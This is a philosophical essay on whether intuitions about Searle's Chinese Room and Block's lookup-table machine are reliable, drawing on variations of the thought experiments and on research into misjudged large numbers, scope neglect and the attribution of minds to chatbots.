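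Searle had another argument against the analogy. Suppose he gets bored in the room and interprets the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game. Someone looking through the window might interpret them as stock-market predictions. He concludes that the system has no meaning of its own. But someone could also assign chess moves to the firings of a Chinese speaker's neurons, and she would still mean what she says. Searle would answer that her neurons cause her thoughts whatever anybody assigns to them. That is plausible, but it depends on which physical processes can cause thoughts, and reinterpreting the symbols can't settle that.

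Searle also denied that his argument had anything to do with common sense, and called its third line a logical truth. If he is right, the calibration argument doesn't apply to that line, but then the room is only an illustration. In the same article, however, he said the Chinese Room had "demonstrated" the line. To the extent that the line depends on the room, it depends on our judgement about an unfamiliar system. The Churchlands estimate that the line carries 90 percent of the weight of his conclusion.

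### Varying one feature at a time

If the intuition is unreliable, we can try to find out what produces it by varying the thought experiment. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett recommended this in their 1981 anthology *The Mind's I*, where they treated a thought experiment as a device with knobs. We can change the system's size, speed, material, or operator, or how closely it imitates a brain, and see whether our verdict changes. If the verdict depends on something irrelevant to understanding, it is poor evidence of whether the system understands.

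People judge that Searle's room and Block's table don't think, but a system need not be enormous to prompt that verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium, each doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing on the results. After four hours, they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking.

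Searle used a similar arrangement, the Chinese gym, to argue that brainlike networks understand no more than ordinary programs. English speakers in a hall do the work of a network's nodes and connections, and none of them knows any Chinese. The Churchlands replied that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either. They also objected that his gym was too small. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, so a simulation with one person for each neuron and one for each connection needs at least 10^14 people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths.

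They thought that if such a system copied all the brain's pathways, we should assume by default that it would think. Others disagree with each other about crowds on this scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil is certain that a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would know Chinese. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagined a gym the size of India and found it very implausible that any such understanding would arise. We can't settle this by intuition. A crowd of 10^14 people is impossible to assemble, but that number is still far smaller than 10^1000 pages, and a reader who rejects both as "too big" ignores most of the difference between them.

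**Speed.** The luminous room suggests that slowness may mislead us. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, agrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that Searle slows down mental computation until we no longer recognise it as understanding, just as the man with the magnet produces waves too slow for us to recognise as light. Dennett makes the stronger claim that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence itself, because a creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it can't look after itself, however complex it is.

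Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett, arguing that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thought or consciousness. According to the encyclopedia, Searle's claim is about understanding rather than quick wits. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding, while Dennett's point works better for practical intelligence. But Maudlin's view is compatible with part of Pinker's, because speed could greatly affect whether we think a system understands without affecting whether it does.

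We can test this by speeding up the man with the printed language model. To answer a short question in about a second, he would need to do more than 400 billion steps a second, and an observer would see a blur of movement and fluent replies. Some readers would probably be more willing to call this understanding than if he took 14,000 years. If so, their original verdict depended partly on his slowness. Speed may matter less for Block's table, because even a very fast search still looks like a search for a stored reply.

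Searle's room contains a man who doesn't understand Chinese, and we naturally look to him to decide whether the room understands it. Margaret Boden, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, objects that the man is a conscious agent, unlike a computer's processor. By taking his point of view, we lose sight of the larger system. If a motor turned the pages instead, nobody inside could report not understanding the symbols.

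Many people would still say that the motor and the paper understand nothing. Searle described a variation in which the man follows a program that specifies which valves to open in a huge set of water pipes, arranged like the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle found it obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. According to the encyclopedia, this verdict rests on the older feeling, familiar from Leibniz's mill, that plumbing isn't the sort of thing that understands, and not simply on the man's failure to understand.

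**Material.** Another case in the encyclopedia changes the material gradually. Surgeons replace one failed neuron in the brain of a man called Otto with an artificial one. Searle operates it by radio from his room, following a program, and it does exactly what the old neuron did. As more neurons fail, Searle takes over each of them. After one replacement, hardly anyone would say that Searle's ignorance of what the signals mean had stopped Otto from understanding English. Once every neuron has been replaced, the case is close to Searle's room, and many people would say that nothing understands. It is hard to say at what point the understanding would have disappeared.

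The case shows that the operator's ignorance is weak evidence that Otto doesn't understand, since the operator is there from the first replacement, when almost everyone agrees that Otto still understands. It doesn't prove that Otto understands at the end. In 1980, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing your brain cells with chips, and wrote that you would probably keep speaking exactly as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it.

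### When the parts judge the whole

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1984 thought experiment in which David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and fully aware of what it did. Each neuron gets doused with neurotransmitters, fires, and squirts neurotransmitters at its neighbours. Cole argued that if someone told the neurons that this activity produced a mind that understood English, they would find this implausible. None of them understands English, and squirting chemicals wouldn't seem to them like a way to produce understanding. But Cole does understand English, so the neurons would be wrong.

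The neurons reason much as Searle does in the room. They know exactly what the parts do, find no understanding there and conclude that the whole has none. Cole concludes that we shouldn't trust the intuitions of whoever implements a system. Pinker makes a related point with a science fiction story in which aliens learn that human heads are full of meat and can't believe that humans think. The aliens get the answer wrong because their experience of minds doesn't include brains like ours.

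Both cases are imaginary, and their writers decided how the neurons and the aliens would react. But we can try something similar on ourselves. The encyclopedia suggests imagining a human brain enlarged, like Leibniz's mill, until we could walk between its neurons. We would see squirts of neurotransmitter but nothing that explains how anyone understands a sentence. Leibniz concluded from the same observation about his mill that perception can't reside in a machine. Searle can't accept that conclusion, because he thinks brains are biological machines that cause understanding. If Searle is right about brains, the feeling that a mechanism is too mindless to understand is wrong about the one mechanism we know produces understanding.

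This is a more serious problem than a lack of testing, because it suggests that the intuition would often reject a system that does understand, if we looked closely enough at its parts. Paper systems may still not understand, since a brain may have something they lack.

### What could overrule the intuition?

An important weakness of the physics analogy is that nobody has measured understanding in a way that could overrule our verdict on the Chinese Room. Common sense about clocks lost its authority because Hafele and Keating could compare the clocks, and Maxwell's theory won acceptance after experimenters produced electromagnetic waves that behaved as he had predicted. Without results like these, physicists would have given us no reason to ignore common sense.

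Searle and Block both stipulate that the system's conversation is perfect. So although behaviour is the obvious thing to check, another conversational test can't show whether the system understands unless we have already decided that good conversation is enough.

Another option is to define understanding as something we can measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1978 Roger Schank said his restaurant program "understood" a story in the sense that it could build a linked causal chain representing the events. We can check whether a program does this, but doing it may not amount to understanding, and by 2015 Schank himself held that no computer can understand what you tell it. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt nevertheless think we need a testable definition, because without one nobody can settle whether a machine understands.

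The Churchlands hope neuroscience will explain how brains extract meaning from sensory signals, and how memory, learning and emotion contribute. We could then ask whether a rulebook does anything similar. They expect such a theory may force us to revise intuitions that now seem secure. Block argued similarly in his 1980 commentary on Searle that theory should sometimes override intuition, and that we might adjust our concept of understanding if robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people. Such a theory is the best candidate for the role measurement played in physics, but it faces Cummins's problem. Researchers would have to start from cases that we already agree involve understanding, and nearly all of these are people and other animals. The theory might then describe how animals understand without showing whether anything else could.

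Understanding also differs from time and light because our judgements help to fix what the word means. Agreement among English speakers couldn't change what a clock does, but if competent speakers consistently refused to apply "understand" to anything that worked like the room, that would be some evidence that the room doesn't understand in their sense of the word. Pinker thinks Searle has found only a fact about when English speakers use the word, and that nothing of scientific importance depends on it. Such a fact wouldn't be enough to tell us what minds can be made of.

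The difficulty is greater for consciousness than for understanding. We can at least list what people who understand Chinese can do, and argue about whether the list is complete. But a system's experiences, if it has any, might not affect what it does in a test, so it is less clear what we should measure.

### Unreliable does not mean false

An unreliable intuition can still be correct. Discounting it removes one reason to think that the room understands nothing, but gives no reason to think that it understands.

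A reader's verdict that a system understands nothing is strong evidence only if readers give it much less often when the system does understand. Suppose they give it 95% of the time when a system understands nothing. If they were good judges, they might give it wrongly only 5% of the time when the system does understand. The verdict would then multiply the odds that the system understands nothing by 95 ÷ 5, or 19, and a person who began at 50% should end at 95%. But if paper and plumbing put readers off so much that they give this verdict 90% of the time even when the system understands, the odds increase by a factor of only 95 ÷ 90, about 1.06, and the same person should move from 50% to about 51%.

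These percentages are invented, and the true figures are unknown. The same calculation applies to people who were already sceptical. Someone who was 90% sure, for other reasons, that the room understands nothing should still be about 90% sure after discounting the intuition. Someone who feels that anything so fluent must understand has no more reason to trust that feeling, because it also came from conversations with people.

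One can reject Searle's intuition as evidence and still accept his verdict about the room, as the Churchlands did. They based their view on the performance of rule-based programs, which had taken far longer than a brain to recognise objects and had difficulty finding the relevant facts in a large store of knowledge. They thought the brain's parallel networks had decisive advantages at such tasks, and that a machine built on similar lines might think.

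## What do experiments show about judging huge numbers and unfamiliar minds?

Nobody has measured how often people judge cases like the Chinese Room wrongly, so we don't know how much to trust their verdict on it. Psychologists have measured how well people judge large numbers, because those questions have known answers. They have also studied what makes people think that a company, a robot or a chatbot has a mind, but they can only record those judgments, not check whether they are right.

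### Where does a million go?

In 2013 experiments, David Landy and colleagues asked American adults to mark where numbers belong on a line running from one thousand at the left end to one billion at the right. If the line were a metre long, a million would belong about a millimetre from the left end. Nautilus reports that about half the participants placed the numbers fairly well, but about 35 percent put a million near the middle, where 500 million belongs, and spaced the other numbers evenly within each half.

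These participants seem to have treated "thousand", "million" and "billion" as equal steps. It is easy to make the same mistake with powers of ten. Someone who had read 10^500 of the Chinese book's 10^1000 pages would have finished only one part in 10^500 of it, even though 10^500 looks like half of 10^1000.

Some of the error in placing numbers on a line, however, may come from reading the notation rather than from a distorted sense of quantity. When Chesney and Matthews (2013), in *Knowledge on the line*, changed how familiar adults were with the symbols for the numbers, adults who would normally space numbers evenly over a given range produced a logarithmic-looking pattern, with small numbers spread out and large ones bunched together. A person who misplaces a million on a line might therefore still handle a million dollars sensibly.

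### Exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be in another five years. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half that number.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the error with a simple model. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1, so people in effect replaced a factor of 2.7 with one of about 1.2. Showing them more of the series didn't help. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception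 of exponential growth*, found a much smaller error with decreasing series, where about a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers rather than graphs met the statistical norm.

Some of the low answers about pollution may have been sensible, because five figures don't show that growth will continue at the same rate, and real pollution can't increase forever. But people also misjudge growth that has already happened. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates rose in nearly a straight line. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

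People have no good reason to expect a lookup table's growth to slow down, because that growth follows from how the table works rather than from an observed trend.

### Do notation and training correct the errors?

Better notation helps but does not remove the problem. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an experiment in which people estimated the spread of a disease over 30 days, starting from 974 cases. One group learned the daily growth rate, and the other learned how many days cases took to double. Each version of each question received between 102 and 116 usable answers.

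| Question | Correct answer | Given the growth rate | Given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread: 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | About 13,000 | 65% biased; median 5,000 | 41% biased; median 15,000 |
| Fast spread: 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | About 1 million | 90% biased; median 15,000 | 67% biased; median 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by changing from fast to slow | About 985,000 | 94% biased; median 8,600 | 87% biased; median 82,000 |

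For the fast spread, stating the doubling time raised the median answer seventeenfold, but the median was still only about a quarter of the correct number. The last question required people to compare two exponential processes, and *Intuition and exponential growth* shows that nearly everyone got it wrong with either wording.

Another remedy is to draw graphs on a logarithmic scale, where each equal distance up the page multiplies the quantity by the same factor. In a study of 122 people, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that predictions were more accurate on such a scale than on an ordinary one. But *The exponential growth bias in graphs* warns that either scale can mislead readers when it doesn't suit the context. A logarithmic scale makes a steep curve look like a gentle line, which is easier to extend but makes it harder to see how much the quantity has changed.

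Lammers's team also reduced the bias in two further experiments by taking participants through the calculation in smaller steps, according to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*. General mathematical education is a less reliable remedy. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of this research, notes that even people with advanced mathematical training show the bias, and that many non-experts overrate their ability to estimate exponential growth.

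Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2017), in *Dealing with Big Numbers*, tested a method called hierarchical alignment for teaching people about quantities far beyond experience, such as nanoseconds or the age of rocks. Learners start with a familiar scale, fit it inside a larger one, and then fit that inside a still larger one. The training made people's estimates of very large times and distances more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other estimates.

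It is hard to see how this training could extend to 10^1000. If each scale were a thousand times larger than the last, a learner who began with a single page would need 333 steps. After about 27 of them, she would have as many pages as there are atoms in the observable universe, and for the remaining 300 or so she would have nothing to compare the pages with. Nautilus reports that unpublished results from Landy suggest that writing out all the zeros makes no difference either, and that powers of ten may confuse people more.

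We can still reason about such numbers by calculation. We don't need to picture 10^1000 pages to work out that they won't fit in the universe. The training experiments suggest that people can correct many of their errors with numbers if they calculate instead of relying on how large a number feels.

### 2,000 birds or 200,000?

People can also read a number correctly and then fail to take account of it. The best-known example is a survey that Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) report in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. In May and June 1991, they asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much their households would pay, through higher prices, for wire-net covers to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each questionnaire gave one of three numbers of birds that the covers would save.

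| Birds saved | Answers used | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

When the number of birds increased a hundredfold, the mean payment increased by only 10 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. Psychologists and economists call this scope neglect or scope insensitivity. The result surprised William Desvousges, who had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

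The data have weaknesses. Desvousges and colleagues discarded 29 percent of the 1,205 completed questionnaires, mostly because people gave no number or said they would pay nothing as a protest against the question. Other rules for discarding answers gave much the same results. Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when such surveys could have influenced how much the company owed. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, says that Exxon put no pressure on them, but the company had an interest in showing that the surveys were unreliable.

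Boyle himself raised a more important objection in a foreword to the 2010 edition. Each shopper saw only one number, whereas people in a market can compare several options. He reports that when researchers let the same person choose among different levels of protection, the answers tend to vary more with the amount. Readers of the Chinese Room, like the shoppers, usually see only one case, a single book of one size. A reader who compared a phrasebook, a 48,000-volume printout and a book of 10^1000 pages might notice differences that no single case reveals.

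Economists still disagree about how common scope neglect is. Critics of these surveys claimed that hardly anyone outside Exxon's teams and Daniel Kahneman's group had tested separate samples of people, and Richard Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys* replied that more than 30 such tests existed. But a test can find that people pay more for a larger benefit without showing that the increase is large enough. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found only three studies that let them judge the size of the increase. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) criticised the criteria behind that judgement in *On the adequacy of scope test results*. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic, and their basic analysis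 gave an ambiguous result. The bird survey therefore doesn't show that people usually ignore a hundredfold difference, although its respondents did.

### Does misjudging size mean misjudging understanding?

No participant in these experiments had to judge whether something understands. A person who thinks a million is halfway to a billion will misjudge the size of a billion-page telephone directory, but she can still judge correctly that it contains only telephone numbers.

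The same might be true of Block's table. For a conversation of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, the table would have 10^300 entries. A reader who allowed for only a fifth of the exponent, as Wagenaar's participants did, would imagine 10^60. That is too small by a factor of 10^240, but it is still more than the number of atoms in the Earth. If she thinks looking up an answer in a list of 10^60 entries involves no understanding, it isn't obvious why she should think differently about the longer list.

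To use the research on numbers against her verdict, someone would have to show that whether a system understands depends on its size, or on something that comes with size, such as how much calculation it does. They would also have to show that she failed to take this into account and would have judged differently if she had.

In the bird survey, offering the same money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 looks like a mistake, because most people who care about saving 2,000 would agree, if asked, that saving 200,000 is better. A reader who judges a small table and an enormous one the same way may be making a similar mistake, or she may have noticed correctly that both only retrieve stored answers. Her indifference to size is evidence of a mistake only if size makes a difference.

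The link seems more promising for Searle's room. A reader told about a man with a rulebook may picture something like a car manual, although a printout of even a fairly small language model would fill a large library. If understanding depends on how complicated the processing is, she has judged a much simpler system than one that could hold the conversation. She is wrong about what the book contains as well as how long it is, so correcting her arithmetic might not be enough to fix the mistake.

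### What makes people attribute a mind?

Researchers have asked more directly about minds in groups, robots and chatbots. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural sentences about a corporation sounded. People found it natural to say that a company intended or believed something, but strange to say that it felt pain or great joy. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily attribute thoughts to a group but resist attributing experiences to it.

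Critics offered other explanations. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery argued that the difference might reflect what companies can do rather than what people think they can experience. Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suggested that when people say a company believes something, they often mean that its members do. If so, we can learn little from such sentences about whether people think a group has a mind of its own, which is what Block's nation of telephone callers was supposed to test. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that people in Hong Kong were more willing than Americans to attribute experiences to groups. One culture's intuition might still be correct, but nobody can defend it by saying that everyone shares it.

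Sytsma and Machery then described a simple robot to philosophers and non-philosophers. Non-philosophers tended to say that the robot saw red but didn't feel pain, while philosophers tended to say it did neither. This suggests that people without philosophical training may not group seeing a colour and feeling a pain as "experiences", so they may understand a survey question about consciousness in general differently from its designers.

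Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have experiences such as feelings and sensations. About two thirds attributed at least some possibility of experience to it, but that includes people who thought it barely possible, so we can't conclude that two thirds believed ChatGPT was conscious. People who used such systems more were more willing to attribute experience to them. They may have learned something from using them, or they may have grown used to treating a fluent program as a person. We can't tell which from the survey. The University of Waterloo's report on the work lists differences between countries and changes in the same people over time as questions for later research.

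*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), a follow-up with 410 participants, separated attributions of experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. The participants then made decisions and could change their answers after receiving advice from a language model. Those who rated the model as more intelligent took its advice more often, but those who attributed more experience to it did so somewhat less often. People evidently distinguish between intelligence and experience when they judge a machine, rather than deciding only whether it has a mind.

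What a chatbot writes about itself strongly affects how conscious it seems to people. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) summarizes an earlier survey in which self-reflection and expressions of emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make a language model seem conscious. However, the same feature made a system seem more conscious to some participants and less conscious to others. The paper adds that such cues need not correspond to whatever would actually make a system conscious. A programmer can add "I might be wrong" to a reply with one line of code, and a lookup table can store it as easily as any other sentence.

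Telling people how a system works doesn't always change their response to it. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) describes research in which people continued to perceive minds in artificial systems after learning that the systems were artificial. It also cites a review which found that users attribute beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. The second finding makes the first harder to interpret, because someone who says that her phone "thinks" she is in Paris may be using a convenient expression. *The Embodied Hijack* doesn't show that everyone who talks this way sincerely believes that the system has a mind.

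Another review, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026), describes these responses to chatbots as over-attribution. It cites a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that one of the company's language models was sentient. His case shows that people with technical knowledge can still be moved by conversation. But calling the responses over-attribution assumes that the systems aren't conscious, which the surveys can't establish.

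These results contrast with the usual response to the Chinese Room. Many people who see a program's conversation are willing to attribute some experience to it, but most people who hear about a man following the program's rules deny that anything there understands. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked mainly about consciousness rather than understanding, and different people judged different systems. Still, it suggests that people's judgments depend heavily on whether they attend to the words or to the mechanism. If people apply both ways of judging to the same program and get opposite answers, at least one of them must often be wrong.

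### Do philosophers agree about the Chinese Room?

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 1,030 philosophers answered a question about whether the Chinese Room understands. Of these, 67.1% accepted or leaned towards the view that it doesn't, 17.8% towards the view that it does, and 14.9% gave some other answer.

A two-thirds majority is large for philosophy, but nearly a third of the respondents didn't join it, so the intuition, or at least the conclusion people draw from it, is not universal among those who know the case best. The respondents were also partly self-selected, since 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed the survey. The researchers assigned the Chinese Room question to a random sixth of these, and the others who answered it had chosen to do extra questions.

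The question's wording makes the result harder to use as evidence about the systems reply. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* gives the full question as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" A philosopher who took this to be about the man could answer "doesn't understand" and still believe that the whole system understands. The wording also leaves it unclear whether people were reporting an immediate judgement or a conclusion reached after years of argument.

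In the same survey, only 26.8% rejected the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and 39.2% accepted or leaned towards it. Slightly different groups answered the two questions, but the gap between the figures is large enough to show that many philosophers who deny that the room understands Chinese don't rule out consciousness in every machine. They must think that a future system could have something the room lacks, or that consciousness doesn't require that kind of understanding. The survey predates ChatGPT by two years, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

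### How could we test the intuition?

No published experiment seems to have asked people about the Chinese Room or a table machine while varying its size, its speed or its visible operator. Researchers could do this fairly easily by describing a system that answers questions in Chinese by running a particular program, and varying the description between participants. The operator could be a man, a motor or an ordinary computer chip, and the reply could take a second or 14,000 years. Each participant would say separately whether the operator understands Chinese, whether the whole system does, and whether anything there has experiences.

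If people denied that the system with the man understands but didn't deny it of the one with the chip, the man's presence would be affecting their verdict, since both systems run the same program. Searle could accept this result. He thinks none of these systems understands, so he would say that the people impressed by the chip were mistaken. To find out who is mistaken, the researchers would need to include some systems that everyone agrees do or don't understand.

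One such system is a Chinese speaker's brain. The researchers could describe it as units squirting chemicals at one another, as in Cole's thought experiment, without calling it a brain. At the other extreme, they could describe a phrasebook with a hundred stored replies. If 95% of participants denied that the phrasebook understands and 90% denied that the brain does, their denials would be very weak evidence that a system lacks understanding. The researchers would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If only 10% denied that the brain understands, a much smaller experiment could show that people can recognise understanding from an unfamiliar description of a mechanism.

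Defenders of the intuition currently have no evidence that it works outside ordinary conversation. If people judged brains and phrasebooks correctly, that would provide some, though it wouldn't prove that people are right about a giant table.

The same experiment could test whether errors about numbers affect people's verdicts. Before hearing about a table machine, half the participants could practise calculating how quickly such tables grow, and the researchers could check that these participants' estimates had improved. If the training made them more or less willing to say that the table understood, misjudged size would have been affecting their verdict. If their estimates improved but they gave the same verdict as the untrained participants, people's trouble with millions and billions would be no reason to distrust that verdict.

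## Does size matter to what the thought experiments are meant to prove?

Someone who can calculate the size of a lookup table may still deny that it understands anything, because she thinks finding a stored answer and copying it out is the same operation in a book of any length and never involves understanding. If so, she doesn't need to picture 10^1000 pages, just as she doesn't need to picture a million-sided polygon to know that it has a million corners.

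Block gives an example of a verdict that rests on a principle like this. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving first in one game and second in the other, and does brilliantly against both. He does this by copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Once we know this, we can't infer anything about his skill from his moves, and we would be no more impressed with his chess if he played a thousand pairs of grandmasters this way.

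### Zero understanding, or very little?

Searle says that a computer's understanding is "zero", unlike his German, which is merely poor. The difference between no understanding and a little matters more for an enormous system than for a small one. Suppose that each entry in a table contributed 10^-100 of the understanding a person has, and that these amounts added up. A table with 10^1000 entries would then have 10^900 times as much understanding as a person. Understanding surely doesn't add up like that, but the example shows how much can depend on whether the amount is exactly zero. Nobody can tell by intuition whether a phrasebook understands nothing or 10^-100 as much as a person does, so the claim that it understands exactly nothing needs a principle to support it.

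Searle's principle is that purely formal rules are never enough for understanding. He also thinks the study of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats and adding machines don't, so he counts a theory as refuted if it implies that a thermostat has beliefs. This seems reasonable for thermostats, but it is less obvious that we can start from the fact that a machine has no beliefs when the machine can converse for an hour.

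### A multiplication table that keeps growing

One way to reach the enormous machine is to enlarge the simple one in steps. julianrdcosta compares two chips that multiply single digits. One is a memory with 100 cells, built from about 3,000 transistors. Given 7 and 8, it reads the cell for that pair and finds 56. The other is a circuit of about 1,500 transistors that works out the answer by adding and shifting, holding partial results along the way. Both chips always give the same answer. Only the second carries out a multiplication, but hardly anyone would say that either chip understands multiplication.

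For numbers of up to n digits, the multiplication table needs 10^(2n) entries, while the schoolbook method needs about n² single-digit multiplications.

| Digits in each number | Entries in the table | Single-digit multiplications by the schoolbook method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 5 | 10^10 | 25 |
| 40 | 10^80 | 1,600 |
| 500 | 10^1000 | 250,000 |

At 500 entries to a page, the two-digit table fills 20 pages. The five-digit table fills 20 million, nearly as many as the printed language model that the man in the room would need. The 40-digit table has about as many entries as the observable universe has atoms, and the 500-digit table has as many entries as the Chinese book has pages. A person with a pencil could work out any single entry in the 500-digit table in about three days, doing one single-digit multiplication a second and not counting the time for additions.

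Looking up an answer takes much less work. If the entries are in order, the machine can compare the question with the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. The booklet needs at most 14 comparisons. The table with 10^1000 entries needs about 3,322, ignoring the problem of reaching them. The printed language model takes 24 billion steps to process a single token. So a reader who pictures a small table is nearly right about how little work the enormous one does, though she badly underestimates how much it stores. This answers the worry that she has judged a much simpler process than the real one, at least for tables.

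Each table contains the previous one, plus more entries of the same sort and a few more comparisons, so it's unclear at which step understanding could enter. If the booklet doesn't understand multiplication, and no enlargement adds any understanding, then the last table doesn't either.

### Small steps that add up

But the same reasoning would show that there are no heaps. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains aren't a heap. This argument is mistaken, even though nobody can name the grain that makes the difference. Likewise, if nobody can name the page at which a table would begin to understand, that doesn't prove that no table could.

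Brains are a stronger counterexample to the claim that adding more of something that doesn't understand can never produce understanding. One neuron understands nothing, and we can't say which additional neuron would change that, yet about 10^11 neurons together can understand Chinese.

In some physical systems, a small increase in size causes an abrupt change in behavior. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of the neutrons escape through the surface. If each split causes 0.99 further splits on average, then after 1,000 rounds the reaction has slowed to about 1/23,000 of its original rate. In a slightly larger lump, each split might cause 1.01 further splits, and after 1,000 rounds the reaction would be about 21,000 times as fast as at the start. Only the larger lump can explode, although the process at each nucleus is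 the same in both.

Unlike the entries in a table, uranium nuclei and neurons act on one another. When the table machine answers a question, it makes its comparisons and copies out one reply. It would print the same reply if every other reply in the book were blank. Adding more entries doesn't make them interact, so nothing in the table corresponds to the extra neutrons that stay inside a larger lump. This seems to me the best reason to extend the verdict on the booklet to the enormous table, and it depends on how the table works rather than on intuitions about paper.

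The unread entries fix what the machine would have said to other questions, which a person who understands Chinese could also have answered. Someone might object that the entries therefore matter. But this objection assumes that covering enough questions amounts to understanding, which is the definition Block set out to refute. The growing table can't settle that dispute, since both sides agree about what each table would print.

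The argument also helps Searle less than Block. In a rulebook, the result of one step goes onto the scratch paper and affects the next, so the steps act on one another. Anyone who reasons by small steps about tables also has to consider Otto, whose neurons Searle replaces one at a time. If no single replacement ends Otto's understanding, the same reasoning implies that he still understands at the end. Searle can't accept this, but Block can, because Otto's artificial neurons affect each other as the old ones did.

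### One exception is enough

Block argued that his lookup-table machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, and a definition covers every possible case, so one possible exception refutes it. He was replying to an objection he had raised himself, using an estimate of 10^1500 possible conversations, that even a correct judgment about the table might not matter if no such table could exist.

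Geometry works the same way. If someone defines a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus refutes the definition, even if its sides are too long to fit in the universe. Block himself draws a comparison with a definition of life that turns out to include paper clips. We could reject that definition without having a better account of life.

However, nobody can prove that the table lacks intelligence, whereas we can prove that a rhombus needn't be a square. A counterexample has to be both possible and a real exception. The appeal to logical possibility shows only that the table is possible, so the argument about retrieval has to show that it lacks intelligence. An opponent can also deny that the machine behaves as an intelligent being would, as *Behaviorism and psychologism* does, and the number of atoms in the universe is irrelevant to that dispute.

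Block's opponents could propose a law of nature instead of a definition, and say that in our world whatever converses well is intelligent. Block replies that such a law would belong to psychology, whereas the laws that rule out his machine belong to physics. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, he says, physics would be different but the laws of human psychology might not be. The example has a minor problem. Under an inverse-cube law, a planet nudged out of a circular orbit would spiral into its sun or drift away, so there might be no people for the laws of psychology to describe. But the example still supports his reply, because those laws could describe how a human mind would work if there were one.

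In a 1978 response to an early version of Block's paper, Dennett proposed a different repair, which counts sensible conversation as intelligent only if the method averts an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside. That seems right. He adds that "averts" could mean postponing the explosion for long enough, in which case some version of his own machine might qualify. It could also mean avoiding the explosion altogether, but then people might not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it too. Shieber's later calculation, which limits a table to less than a minute of conversation, makes it hard to believe that a pure table could postpone the explosion for long enough.

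Block's last reply to Dennett describes a different machine. A computer stores the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move to work out what you would type. The amount of calculation need not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block thinks this computer isn't intelligent either, but he says only that this is arguable and admits that his case is incomplete. It is certainly weaker than his case against the table, because the computer doesn't retrieve its replies and each of its results affects the next.

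### Moon-sized cows

Some critics refuse to consider the impossible case at all. French (2000), in *The Chinese Room*, compares Searle's premise to the supposition that cows are as big as the moon. He thinks we can reasonably stop listening to an argument that begins that way, however logical the rest may be. He accepts that we can discuss what would happen if the working week were 30 hours long, but not what would happen if Lee Harvey Oswald were an ice-cream cone, and he doesn't say what separates the acceptable false premises from the unacceptable ones.

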